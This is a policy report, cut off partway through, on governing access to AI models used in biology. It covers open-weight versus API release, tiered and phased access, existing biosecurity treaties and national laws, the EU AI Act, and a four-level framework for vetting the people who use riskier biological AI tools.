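# International biosecurity standards for AI-enabled biology and the staged widening of access

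## Biological AI tools and what widening access means

Biological AI tools are AI models that learn from biological data, such as protein and genome sequences, to predict or design biology. Researchers use them to work out a protein's shape, estimate what a mutation will do and propose new proteins that might become medicines. Some tools can now write whole genomes. One research group used them to design viruses that infect bacteria, and several of the designs worked in the laboratory. The same abilities could help someone who wants to cause harm. Most rules for dangerous biological research predate these tools and apply to pathogens and the laboratories that hold them. They don't settle who should be able to use the tools, in what form and on what conditions, or whether one country's policy can work if others choose differently.

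### Three kinds of system

A general-purpose AI model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, learns from broad data and can perform many tasks, including in biology. Biologists mostly use these models to summarise papers, write code, plan experiments and suggest why an experiment failed. Developers also use them to build agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and operate other software. San Francisco staff at CZ Biohub, a biomedical research institute, helped build one example for medical research, the Virtual Lab. CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’* describes this system, in which a human scientist guides a team of agents with different specialties. Someone seeking treatments for an emerging disease could use such a team for help that would otherwise require a virologist, an immunologist and a data specialist.

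A biological AI tool performs a narrow task, typically taking a sequence or a structure and returning a prediction or a new design. The best-known, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. When COVID-19 appeared, six weeks passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence and the first laboratory-solved structure of the protein that vaccines had to target. The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) estimates that AlphaFold or a similar tool could now predict the structure of a comparable protein in hours.

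In an automated laboratory, robots do the physical work of mixing, heating and measuring, and software decides what they try next. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* describes how the company connected its GPT-5 model to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks. The model designed batches of experiments, the robots ran them, and the results shaped the next batch. The goal was to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins outside living cells, a technique useful in drug research. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, researchers from the two companies reported a cost per gram 40% below the best earlier result, with 27% more protein per litre.

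General-purpose AI agents and specialised biological tools increasingly work together. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that agents can now operate these tools through a chat window, which opens the tools to people who could not have run them before. It is unclear how much this adds to the risk, because few researchers have studied it. But a rule for one kind of system may not cover what a combination can do. A protein-design tool on its own is a moderate concern in the scheme of Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, and a greater one when its user can also order DNA or hand the work to an automated laboratory.

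A general-purpose model takes requests in ordinary language, so its developer can train it to refuse some of them. A biological AI tool mostly handles sequences and structures, and it has no representation of what the user wants the result for. Chan and colleagues conclude that refusal training transfers poorly to such tools. Most of the protection therefore has to come from outside the model, which is why so much of the debate concerns access.

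### From a design on a screen to an organism

A biological design starts as a string of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA or protein. Turning that string into a living thing takes several steps, each carried out by different people or organizations, and a rule could apply at any step. For example, a laboratory may want a new protein for a vaccine.

The developer of a biological AI tool first gathers training data, which affects what the model can later do. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites two large biological AI tools whose developers left out certain viral data, and which then did worse on virus-related tests. A rule at this stage would govern who may obtain the most sensitive data. The developer then trains the model and decides whether and how to share it. A rule at this second stage could require a test for misuse-relevant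 capabilities, meaning those that would help someone cause biological harm. Once the laboratory seeks to use the tool, whoever hosts it can ask who the laboratory's staff are and what they are working on, and can watch for unusual patterns of use.

To turn its sequence from a computer file into physical DNA, the laboratory usually sends it to a company that makes DNA to order. The National Academies committee calls this step a critical chokepoint between the digital and the physical. Before making anything, the company can do synthesis screening, which means checking the customer and comparing the order with sequences known to be dangerous.

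The laboratory then uses the DNA to make the protein, in cells or in a test tube, and tests whether it does what the model predicted. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI-generated designs often fail and that only real-world testing identifies the ones that work. The gap between a design and a working result is much wider for an organism than for a protein. Chan and colleagues treat designing a protein, writing a genome-length sequence, building a viable organism and building one with hazardous properties as separate technical achievements. As of September 2026, they knew of no published study that had used AI to design a new human pathogen and then confirmed the design by experiment. Experiments on uplift, the advantage that AI gives people beyond their other resources, have mostly found more of it in computer work than in laboratory work. Laboratory rules cover this stage through permits,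 safety committees and, in automated laboratories, a requirement that a person approve risky steps before the robots take them.

The last point is release, when a biological agent leaves the laboratory by accident or design. Governments can require permission for deliberate releases, but for the rest they depend on defences that work whatever the source of an outbreak, such as disease surveillance, vaccines and cleaner indoor air. ("Release" also has a second sense in this field, the publication of an AI model. The two have little in common except that both are hard to reverse.)

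The stage at which a rule applies determines whom it burdens. Restrictions on training data affect everyone who later uses the model, the great majority of whom have harmless projects. A check on DNA orders doesn't affect people who only work on a computer, but it comes late in the process, when preventing harm depends entirely on the screener recognising the danger.

### Biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use research

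Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure to biological agents and their accidental escape, while biosecurity means preventing their theft, misuse and deliberate release. A torn glove, for example, is a biosafety problem, and a missing vial is a biosecurity problem. Some measures, such as a locked door, may help with both.

The definitions of biosafety and biosecurity matter for AI because a body with a mandate for "biosecurity" may not have one for software. The World Health Organization's definition of biosecurity covers data, skills and information as well as biological agents. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which came out of a dialogue among experts from the United States, China, Russia, India and other countries, adopts that definition and extends it to the theft or misuse of model weights and AI tools. It also extends biosafety to harm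 from a model's own mistakes, such as confidently wrong output. Organisations from all four of those countries endorsed the recommendations. However, INHR cautions that many terms in this area have no globally agreed definition and that its glossary is only for that document.

Dual-use research is research intended for good whose results could also cause harm. A tool that predicts how readily a new virus will spread helps vaccine developers prepare, but it could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Because nothing in the tool separates the two uses, few people in the debate argue for either banning such tools or ignoring them. The dispute is about which checks justify the burden they place on legitimate research.

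### Weights that nobody can recall, and access that a host can withdraw

An AI model has three main parts, which its developer can share or withhold separately. The code sets out the model's architecture and algorithms, the training data are the examples it learns from, and the weights are the numbers it has learned. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) explains what sharing each part allows others to do. Code alone lets other scientists judge the method, but the model does nothing useful until someone trains it. With code and data, a skilled team with enough computing power can build a model of equal performance. With code and weights, anyone with the skill and hardware can run the finished model, alter it and pass it on without anyone monitoring them.

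A model is "open-weight" if its developer lets anyone download the weights. (Strictly, "open source" also requires the code and the data, though many people use the terms loosely.) *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says open-weight models have "no undo button". A hosting site can take the files down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real barrier to casual misusers, but this doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded. The developer can't make those people install a later fix. They can also remove built-in safeguards, and a licence that forbids this is hard to enforce against someone the developer can't identify. National borders don't stop copies from spreading either, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts managing open-weight misuse as a shared international interest.

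An application programming interface (API) lets users send requests to the host's servers and receive answers, while the weights stay with the host. The host can log requests, block some of them, repair a safeguard overnight or close an account. These controls can also obstruct legitimate research. AlphaFold 3's developers had planned to keep API users of this later version of the protein tool from designing certain viral sequences, and the restriction shut out experts who were working on a vaccine. One of the scientists involved told the National Academies committee that the researchers got access after a delay of several weeks. A host can loosen a restriction that is too strict or tighten one that is too weak, but it cannot take back designs that users have already saved, and it loses control if someone steals the weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed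 public case of such a theft.

Chan and colleagues rank access control above the other safeguards. Monitoring, output screening and revoking access all depend on the developer controlling the model, and publishing the weights ends that control. This has already happened with many biological AI tools. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe examined 57 leading tools and rated 13 of them (23%) as having high potential for misuse. Eight of those 13 (61.5%) were fully open source. Another survey found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

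Open weights matter a great deal to researchers who want to adapt a model, check its results or keep sensitive data on their own machines. But a downloaded model is of little use to a laboratory without the computers and expertise to run it, and Carter and Butchello argue that a well-designed API can reach more people. "Widening access" can therefore mean letting more people use a model, letting existing users do more with it, or releasing more of the model itself, and a host can reverse the first two.

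### Tiered access and phased access

Managed access limits a tool or dataset to vetted users, usually with conditions and monitoring. Tiered access is a form of managed access that applies stricter checks where the risk is higher, so different users have different levels of access at the same time. A phased access regime widens or narrows access over time, in stages, depending on whether stated conditions are met.

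Suppose a university builds a tool that designs proteins for gene therapy. Under tiered access, anyone may send it requests through a website, while a laboratory that proves its identity and purpose may download the weights. These rules could stay the same for years. Under a phased regime, the university might give access only to verified laboratories at first. It would open the website to everyone once independent testers had found no serious misuse-relevant capability and monitoring had run for a year without a grave incident, and close it again if a later test gave worse results. Each stage can have tiers, but a phased regime also needs a condition that someone can check, a body with the authority to decide whether the tool has met it, and a procedure for restoring restrictions.

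Most published proposals for biological AI tools are tiered, but they include little about how the tiers would change. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes three tiers of user checks modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. Carter and Butchello, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, want their tiered framework updated as technology advances and uncertainty about risk falls, but they don't specify which findings would lead to which changes. Bloomfield and colleagues go a little further with their levels for pathogen data. An expert board would regularly revisit the details, and policymakers would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that was causing a significant outbreak. This condition would widen access in response to an emergency, rather than to evidence that wider access has become safer.

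The closest proposals to phased access come from work on AI in general. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can contain the risks. Bengio and colleagues describe "staged" release, in which a developer gives a model to progressively larger groups and checks for faults before each expansion. Both approaches offer grounds for widening access, but neither can reverse it once the weights are public. A regime designed to preserve the power to narrow access therefore has to treat publishing the weights as irreversible and require stronger evidence for it than for opening an API to more users.

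Five competing views of how to govern access differ over where the main check belongs. One is to vet the people who use the riskier tools, much as a bank vets its customers. Another is to restrict the small share of pathogen data from which models could learn dangerous abilities, and to leave most other biological data open. Supporters of synthesis screening would also leave the design tools open, and would instead check DNA orders, the point at which a design becomes physical. A more sceptical group would restrict a tool only when tests show that it is dangerous, arguing that fears about capability have often exceeded the evidence. The fifth view starts from fairness between countries and treats access as an entitlement, so anyone who wants to withhold it must justify doing so. Its concerns also matter to organisations that accept managed access. CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness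 Innovations, which funds vaccine development, is building an AI system for pandemic preparedness with controls on who may use it. CEPI says one of its main difficulties is ensuring that responsible users anywhere in the world can get the data and tools they need.

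## The rules that already govern dangerous biological research

Whether an existing rule on dangerous biological research applies to an AI model depends mostly on whether the rule bans a purpose or regulates a list of items. A ban on a purpose, such as making a weapon, covers anyone who uses AI for that purpose. A list-based rule covers only the listed items, which almost never include AI models.

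### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, and nearly every country belongs to it. Article I bans members from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, such as preventing disease. It also bans equipment and delivery systems designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

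This test depends on purpose. A laboratory may grow a deadly pathogen to test a vaccine, but keeping the same culture without a peaceful reason is illegal. The ban applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers a virus designed by an AI model as fully as one found in nature. The members have confirmed at several review conferences that Article I applies to all relevant advances in science.

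An AI model is neither an agent nor a toxin, and one built to design medicines isn't equipment designed for hostile use, so a government that lets its universities publish protein-design tools would not be in breach of Article I. A government that trained a model for a biological weapons programme probably would be, since the article bans developing such weapons as well as having them.

Article III forbids members to transfer banned items to anyone, or to help any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire them. Supplying an AI tool to another country's weapons programme would count as help. But if a state allows a laboratory to post a model's weights openly for peaceful research, and a weapons programme elsewhere downloads them, the text doesn't make clear whether the state has assisted that programme. The members have not agreed on an answer.

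Article IV requires each member to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory. The United States, for example, made it a crime to develop a biological weapon or knowingly to assist a foreign state or organisation in doing so, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. This article is probably the best legal basis in the treaty for national rules on AI tools, because a government could conclude that prevention now requires controls on some models. But the choice of measures belongs to each government. Two members could reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both claim to comply. (Article X, on peaceful exchange, gives them a further reason to disagree.)

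No international body checks compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty has only a small support unit in Geneva with no power to inspect, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation in The Hague with its own inspectors. Talks on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, and members are now discussing verification again. Members are supposed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks, but many don't submit them, and the forms don't cover AI models. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did so in 2022 over laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected its proposal for an investigation.

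### Resolution 1540 and export controls

The convention binds states but not terrorist groups or lone scientists. The Security Council addressed this gap in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which binds all UN members, including the few that never joined the convention. Every country must have laws that stop non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and that punish their accomplices and financiers. Countries must also secure dangerous materials and control their export.

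Resolution 1540 requires controls on "related materials", which include technology someone could use to design a weapon, but only if a treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list already covers it. The resolution therefore extends to biological AI tools only as far as those other instruments do. A committee of the Council collects countries' reports and matches governments that want help with those that offer it, but it can't punish a country for having weak laws.

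The most influential control lists come from the Australia Group, an informal arrangement in which 42 countries and the European Union have agreed on which exports should require a licence. The lists cover pathogens, toxins, equipment such as large fermenters, and some related technology and software. The group has no legal powers, so its participants apply the lists through their own export laws. China and Russia are not participants.

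"Technology" here means the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use a listed item, so know-how sent by email can need a licence just as a machine does. Software needs a licence only if the lists name it. The entry closest to biological AI concerns software written for certain DNA synthesisers that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. The entry doesn't cover a stand-alone model that returns a sequence to its user but doesn't run such a machine.

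Exporters also need a licence for an unlisted item if their government warns them that a buyer may want it for biological weapons. This rule could stop the sale of a design tool to a suspicious customer, but it does little about public downloads, because the controls don't apply to information or software in the public domain, or to basic scientific research. A laboratory may therefore not need permission to post a model publicly, even though a company may need it to send a similar proprietary model and the related know-how to a single foreign client.

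The United States has tried going further. In January 2025 its Commerce Department began requiring licences to export certain laboratory instruments that produce large amounts of detailed biological data, partly because such data could train biological AI models. That month it also issued a rule to control exports of the weights of the most powerful closed AI models, but in May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule would not have covered biological tools anyway, because it exempted models with published weights and its threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, far more than any such tool had used.

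### Guidance from the WHO and from Tianjin

Voluntary guidance covers more than export law because its terms don't all have to be legally enforceable. The World Health Organization's 2022 *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* sets out nine values and principles and a six-step approach to managing risk, with checklists for governments, research institutions, funders, publishers and others.

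WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) explains how different groups might use the framework. Governments can draw on it when writing laws, and research institutions can use its guidance to set up boards that review dual-use work. Laboratory leaders should assess how harmful and transmissible an organism is and how someone might misuse it. Companies should follow good industry practice and work closely with regulators. The framework doesn't explicitly mention biodefence research, but WHO considers its tools suitable for it and says using them there can support the Biological Weapons Convention and compliance with Resolution 1540.

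WHO also acknowledges in the document that no international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research. Many journals have started their own checks on manuscripts but apply them inconsistently. Without a common method for judging experiments, countries can't simply extend one to AI models.

The Q&A doesn't mention AI. The WHO's approach could still cover it, because the WHO includes information and skills in its definition of biosecurity and, in the Q&A, asks governments to guard against misuse of biological "technologies, and tools". A university could already send a new model to its dual-use review board, but the board would have to decide for itself what to test for and which results would justify keeping the weights private.

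The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines are about the conduct of scientists. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, produced them in 2021 as a model for institutions' own codes. WHO lists their ten elements:

- ethical standards
- laws and norms
- responsible conduct of research
- respect for research participants
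- management of the research process
- education and training
- dissemination of findings
- public engagement
- the role of institutions
- international cooperation

The elements on research management and dissemination apply most naturally to AI. Under the first, scientists should look for risks throughout a project, and under the second, they should weigh the benefits of sharing results against the chance of misuse. A biologist deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to weigh the same things. The guidelines leave the decision to the scientist and the institution, and set no penalty for a bad one. Their main value for a future standard may be political, since Chinese and American institutions wrote them together.

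### The US policy of July 2026

The United States has no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable legal penalties, apart from the Federal Select Agent Program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). That programme controls specific dangerous agents and toxins. The government influences most other work mainly through the conditions on its research funding, which it has just rewritten.

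The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July. It carries out a 2025 executive order and replaces a 2024 policy on dual-use research and potential pandemic pathogens.

#### From lists to outcomes

The older policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens and types of experiment. A law firm's analysis published by Mondaq considers the move away from lists the most important conceptual change. Researchers must now ask what their work could bring about, whichever organism they use. The policy names seven outcomes:

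1. making an agent more harmful
2. weakening immunity or vaccines against it
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or rebuilding an extinct or eradicated agent

A project counts as "dangerous gain-of-function research" if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of these outcomes, and it must be capable of causing significant harm to society, such as a surge of patients that hospitals can't handle or heavy losses in agriculture. ("Gain of function" means giving an organism a new or stronger property.)

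This approach suits AI-designed biology better than a list does, because no list includes an organism that has never existed. The new policy defines biological agents to include engineered and synthesised ones, so a laboratory that wanted to build a dangerous AI-generated design would not be exempt just because the design was new.

#### What the policy prohibits and what it sends for review

Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research at home or abroad. They may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could produce one of the seven outcomes, only after an independent review. They may not fund life sciences research in a country of concern, or research abroad by an institution or individual of concern. Before funding other foreign research that could threaten health or security, an agency must assess the risk and whether the institution can supervise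 the work adequately.

The scientist who leads the project must first state in writing whether the proposal meets either gain-of-function definition. If it might, the scientist weighs the risks and benefits with an institutional committee that has at least five members with relevant expertise. If the funding agency is still interested, it asks for a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. It forwards both to a single national body, the independent third-party review body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable. An expedited review, for emergencies or national security, should take no more than 30 days.

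The review body makes sure that a project falls outside the prohibited category, if necessary after changes to the experiments. It doesn't license dangerous experiments. It may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists said their work raised no concern. The policy lists the expertise the body's members should have, from microbiology and ethics to cybersecurity and law enforcement. AI and computational biology are not on the list, though the body can add other fields.

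Once a project is funded, the institution must review it at least once a year. If the work might now meet the definition of prohibited research, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and be barred from federal life sciences grants for up to five years. An institution may also be held responsible for a researcher's violation. The Mondaq analysis warns that funding recipients could also be liable under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, because they must certify compliance to be paid.

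The policy has little power over privately funded research. An institution that takes federal life sciences funds must review all of its research, including privately funded projects, and report the risky ones each year. A company without federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks. The U.S. government concedes that it would need new legislation to stop all such research by American organisations.

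#### The dispute over the definitions

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects that the line between "dangerous" and "potential" is ambiguous, and that broad definitions combined with severe penalties will hold back research on infectious disease. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from ASPR, the federal office for health emergency preparedness, describes the change as replacing several complex and subjective standards with a single clear one. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who has campaigned against such experiments for years, also dismisses ASM's objection, pointing out that most of the seven outcomes go back to a well-known 2004 report.

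He is right that the outcomes are familiar, but the complaint is about probability. Under the policy, research has "potential" when experts would see a non-trivial likelihood of a listed outcome. The policy never defines the "substantial risk" that turns reviewable research into prohibited research, so a laboratory whose project falls between the two can't tell from the text whether to prepare for a review or abandon the project.

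AI makes this line harder to draw. Suppose a model predicts that one of 50 proposed variants of a virus would spread more easily. Such predictions are often wrong, and the scientist may have no other evidence. The policy doesn't specify how much weight to give the prediction, so two institutional committees could judge the same output differently.

#### Purely computational work

The policy applies to a proposal to create or modify a dangerous agent even if the design came from a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing models and software and using them to design new biological agents, unless the research involves an entity of concern.

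A university team can train a model to predict how mutations affect a virus, use it to generate designs and publish the weights without breaking the policy's prohibition. If the team then seeks a grant to make some of those designs in the laboratory, the rules on gain-of-function research apply. If it does only computational work but brings in a foreign partner institution on the list of entities of concern, federal money becomes unavailable. For computational work, the prohibition therefore depends on who takes part, regardless of what the model can do.

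The government may revisit this exemption. The White House science office is to assemble a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, and it must review the whole policy at least every four years. Separate US rules on DNA orders, issued in November 2026, put duties on DNA suppliers and their customers but, as the Congressional Research Service observes, not necessarily on developers of AI tools.

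#### Whether the guidance has arrived

Much of this depends on instructions from the funding agencies, for which the policy gives two different deadlines. Its opening section allows 180 days, which run out on 16 January 2027, but a later section allows 120, which ended on 17 November 2026. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of biology societies, uses the shorter period and adds that agencies had 90 days to set up the review body.

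The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, seems to have used nearly all of the shorter period or missed the deadline. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still listed the NIH requirements as pending in a version with entries up to 16 November, one day before the deadline. NIH can move quickly, as it did when it published instructions on the new DNA-order rules eight days after the White House issued them.

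Because of the delay, laboratories remain under a suspension that began in 2025. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, research the agency had already flagged as potentially dangerous stays paused until its own requirements are ready, though some of that work might turn out to be permissible. The more finely graded system that should replace the suspension has mostly not been put into practice.

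NIH is also rewriting its laboratory safety rules. A draft released in August 2026 would extend them from work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material to a broader range of hazardous biological research.

### China and Canada

China's Biosecurity Law took effect in April 2021. Its scope includes epidemics, laboratory safety, invasive species, antimicrobial resistance, genetic resources and biological weapons. It divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk according to the harm it could do to public health, agriculture or the environment. Only organisations legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk work, and they must get approval for it or register it. Anyone who carries out prohibited research can face large fines and a ban from the field for ten years or for life.

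Like the new US policy, the Chinese law classifies research by its possible harm, but unlike that policy it applies regardless of who funds the research. The law doesn't mention AI models, but its definition of biotechnology research includes using science and engineering to understand, modify, synthesise or use living things. A regulator could interpret this to include biological design done on a computer, although the approval system is clearly meant for laboratory projects.

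The law directly covers one type of data. Chinese organisations must report to the authorities and submit a backup copy before they give foreign organisations information from human genetic resources, such as genome data. This could affect which datasets a foreign developer can train on. But the rule protects the genetic information of China's population, while the data that most worry biosecurity experts come from pathogens.

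Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, fully in force since 2015, is narrower and has a simpler structure. Anyone who produces, possesses, uses or transfers a regulated human pathogen or toxin generally needs a licence. This applies to private companies as well as universities. People who handle the most sensitive agents need a security clearance. Organisations applying for a research licence must also explain how they will manage risks, including dual-use risks.

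The Canadian law also lists pathogens, but it covers unlisted ones if they belong to one of the higher risk groups. Work with a dangerous new organism would therefore need a licence once someone had made it, but designing it with a model would not, because the Act regulates activities with physical material. The Act closes the gap that the US policy leaves for private laboratories, but like that policy it leaves computational work unregulated.

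### What AI law adds

AI law regulates the models themselves. The most developed example is the European Union's AI Act, which has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when a general-purpose model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train.

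A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show how. The code's safety chapter lists four risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model must assess, including the risk that the model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. The provider must decide in advance what level of risk it would accept, evaluate the model against that level and report the results to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission can fine a provider that breaches the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

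Specialised biological tools mostly fall outside this system because its duties apply only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines by their "significant generality" and ability to do many different tasks well. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as probably general-purpose if it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. They give models of weather and physical systems as examples that may be very large but still too narrow to count.

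For example, Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute in California, took roughly 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, which is well over the first threshold. But it outputs DNA sequence, so it fails the test on language and images. Even if the Commission decided that designing many kinds of genetic sequence was general enough, Evo 2 would still be below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and the duty to assess biological risk applies at that level. The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which would cover many academic tools even if they met the other tests.

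There are some exceptions. A chatbot with further training in biology is still a general-purpose model, and a future system that combined fluent language with sequence design probably would be too. Under the code, access to tools, including other AI models, can also add to a model's risk. If a general-purpose agent can operate a protein-design tool, the agent's provider should consider what the two can do together, but the tool's developer has no matching duty.

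California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons. Its scope is similarly limited, covering only broadly trained models built for general use that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Federal law has nothing comparable. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has enacted no legislation giving agencies broad powers over AI, in biology or elsewhere.

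These thresholds make sense for chatbots, where more computing power has tended to bring broader abilities, but they are a poor guide to biological tools. A small model trained on the right pathogen data could be more useful for causing harm than a much larger one trained on harmless proteins, and neither would come near the thresholds in European or Californian law.

### How far each instrument reaches

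| Instrument | Legal force | What it covers | Does it reach AI tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Binding treaty without a verification body | Developing, acquiring or transferring biological weapons, by any method | It covers using a tool to make a weapon, but doesn't regulate tools built for peaceful work |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | Binding on all UN members | National laws against non-state weapons programmes, and controls on related materials and technology | Only where a treaty, arrangement or national list already covers the tool |
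| Australia Group | Informal, applied through participants' export laws | Listed pathogens, toxins and equipment, with some technology and software | Rarely: one narrow software entry, plus sales to suspicious buyers; public-domain software is exempt |
| WHO framework | Voluntary | Risks across the life sciences, including dual-use research | An institution could apply it to them, but the 2026 Q&A has no guidance on AI |
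| Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines | Voluntary | Conduct of scientists and their institutions | Only through scientists' own decisions about research and publication |
| US Federal Select Agent Program | Binding, with legal penalties | Specific dangerous agents and toxins | No |
| US policy of July 2026 | Condition of federal funding | Research that could produce any of seven dangerous outcomes, and some foreign research | Not purely computational work, unless an entity of concern takes part |
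| China's Biosecurity Law | Binding, whoever funds the work | Biotechnology research by level of risk, laboratories and genetic resources | Not by name, though regulators could read it broadly; it restricts some human genetic data |
| Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act | Binding, whoever funds the work | Activities with regulated human pathogens and toxins | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act is binding; the code is voluntary | General-purpose models, with biological risk assessed for the most capable | Yes for the most capable general-purpose models; most specialised biological tools are outside |
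| California's frontier AI law | Binding | Very large, broadly trained models | Yes for the largest general-purpose models, not for specialised biological tools |

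## The case for vetting who uses the riskier tools

Supporters of managed access point out that nobody can reliably tell from a DNA or protein sequence alone what it will do in a living thing. Software can compare a design with known pathogens and toxins, but it may miss a harmful design that resembles none of them. Feldman and colleagues conclude that a tool's host should ask whether it can trust the person requesting a design, because it can't dependably judge the design itself. A vaccine researcher and an attacker might request similar sequences, but they are less likely to have similar employers, publication records and colleagues who will vouch for them.

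Other safeguards depend on limiting access to the complete model. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, reviewed protections that developers could build into design tools, such as filters on a model's output and signed records of how a user arrived at a design, many of which users with the complete model could remove. They also argued that developers have more choices than "fully open" and "fully closed". Many users need only a model's output, and only a few developers need to work on its internals.

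Biologists already accept checks of this kind. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on volunteers, shares it only with applicants it considers genuine researchers. GISAID, a database of virus genomes, requires an institutional email address and agreement to its terms. Some AI companies also vet users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have trusted access programmes for advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Supporters present vetting as only a partial defence. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) places it within one of four lines of defence. The other three are control of materials such as DNA, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond to an attack and trace who was behind it.

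### Four risk levels and two kinds of access

The most detailed version of this view is the framework Carter and Butchello wrote in January 2026 for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. Under this framework, what a user must show depends on how much the tool could help someone cause harm and how much of the tool the user would receive.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
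|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | A large, general model of protein or genome sequences, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | A model that designs variants of one virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
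| 4 (high) | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

Above level 1, the condition for API access is one step looser than the condition for the full model, because the host can watch what API users do. Even at level 4, the framework allows some outsiders to have the weights, so it has no level for a tool that its developer should share with nobody.

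To assign a tool to a level, a developer starts by considering how someone might misuse it. Carter and Butchello list misuse scenarios for eight types of tool, adapted from the Global Risk Index, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe's survey of leading tools. Three other factors can raise the level. The first is new experimental data, especially about pathogens, because such data are scarce and may give a model abilities that no other model has. The second is the ability to produce working designs very different from anything in nature, which is more concerning if experiments have confirmed that the designs work. The third is generality, or good performance across many organisms.

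The paper gives no formula for combining these factors. Its level 2 example is highly general, which should raise its level, but it has no experimental validation. A developer could reasonably release such a model's weights to identifiable users, and another laboratory could show a year later that its designs work. The model would then deserve a higher level, but the developer could apply the stricter conditions only to new users.

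Ideally, a developer would also consult biosecurity specialists about who might misuse the tool, what else those people would need and where they would probably fail. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many developers can't get this help, and they offer their levels as a starting point for people who have to decide without it. They expect relatively few tools to reach levels 3 and 4.

### What users have to show

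Users of a level 1 tool face no checks. To count as "identifiable" and "legitimate", a user needs both an email address or phone number that passes an automated check and a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological AI. An institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation can establish that link. If the host doesn't recognise the institution, it can look for a website or other public information.

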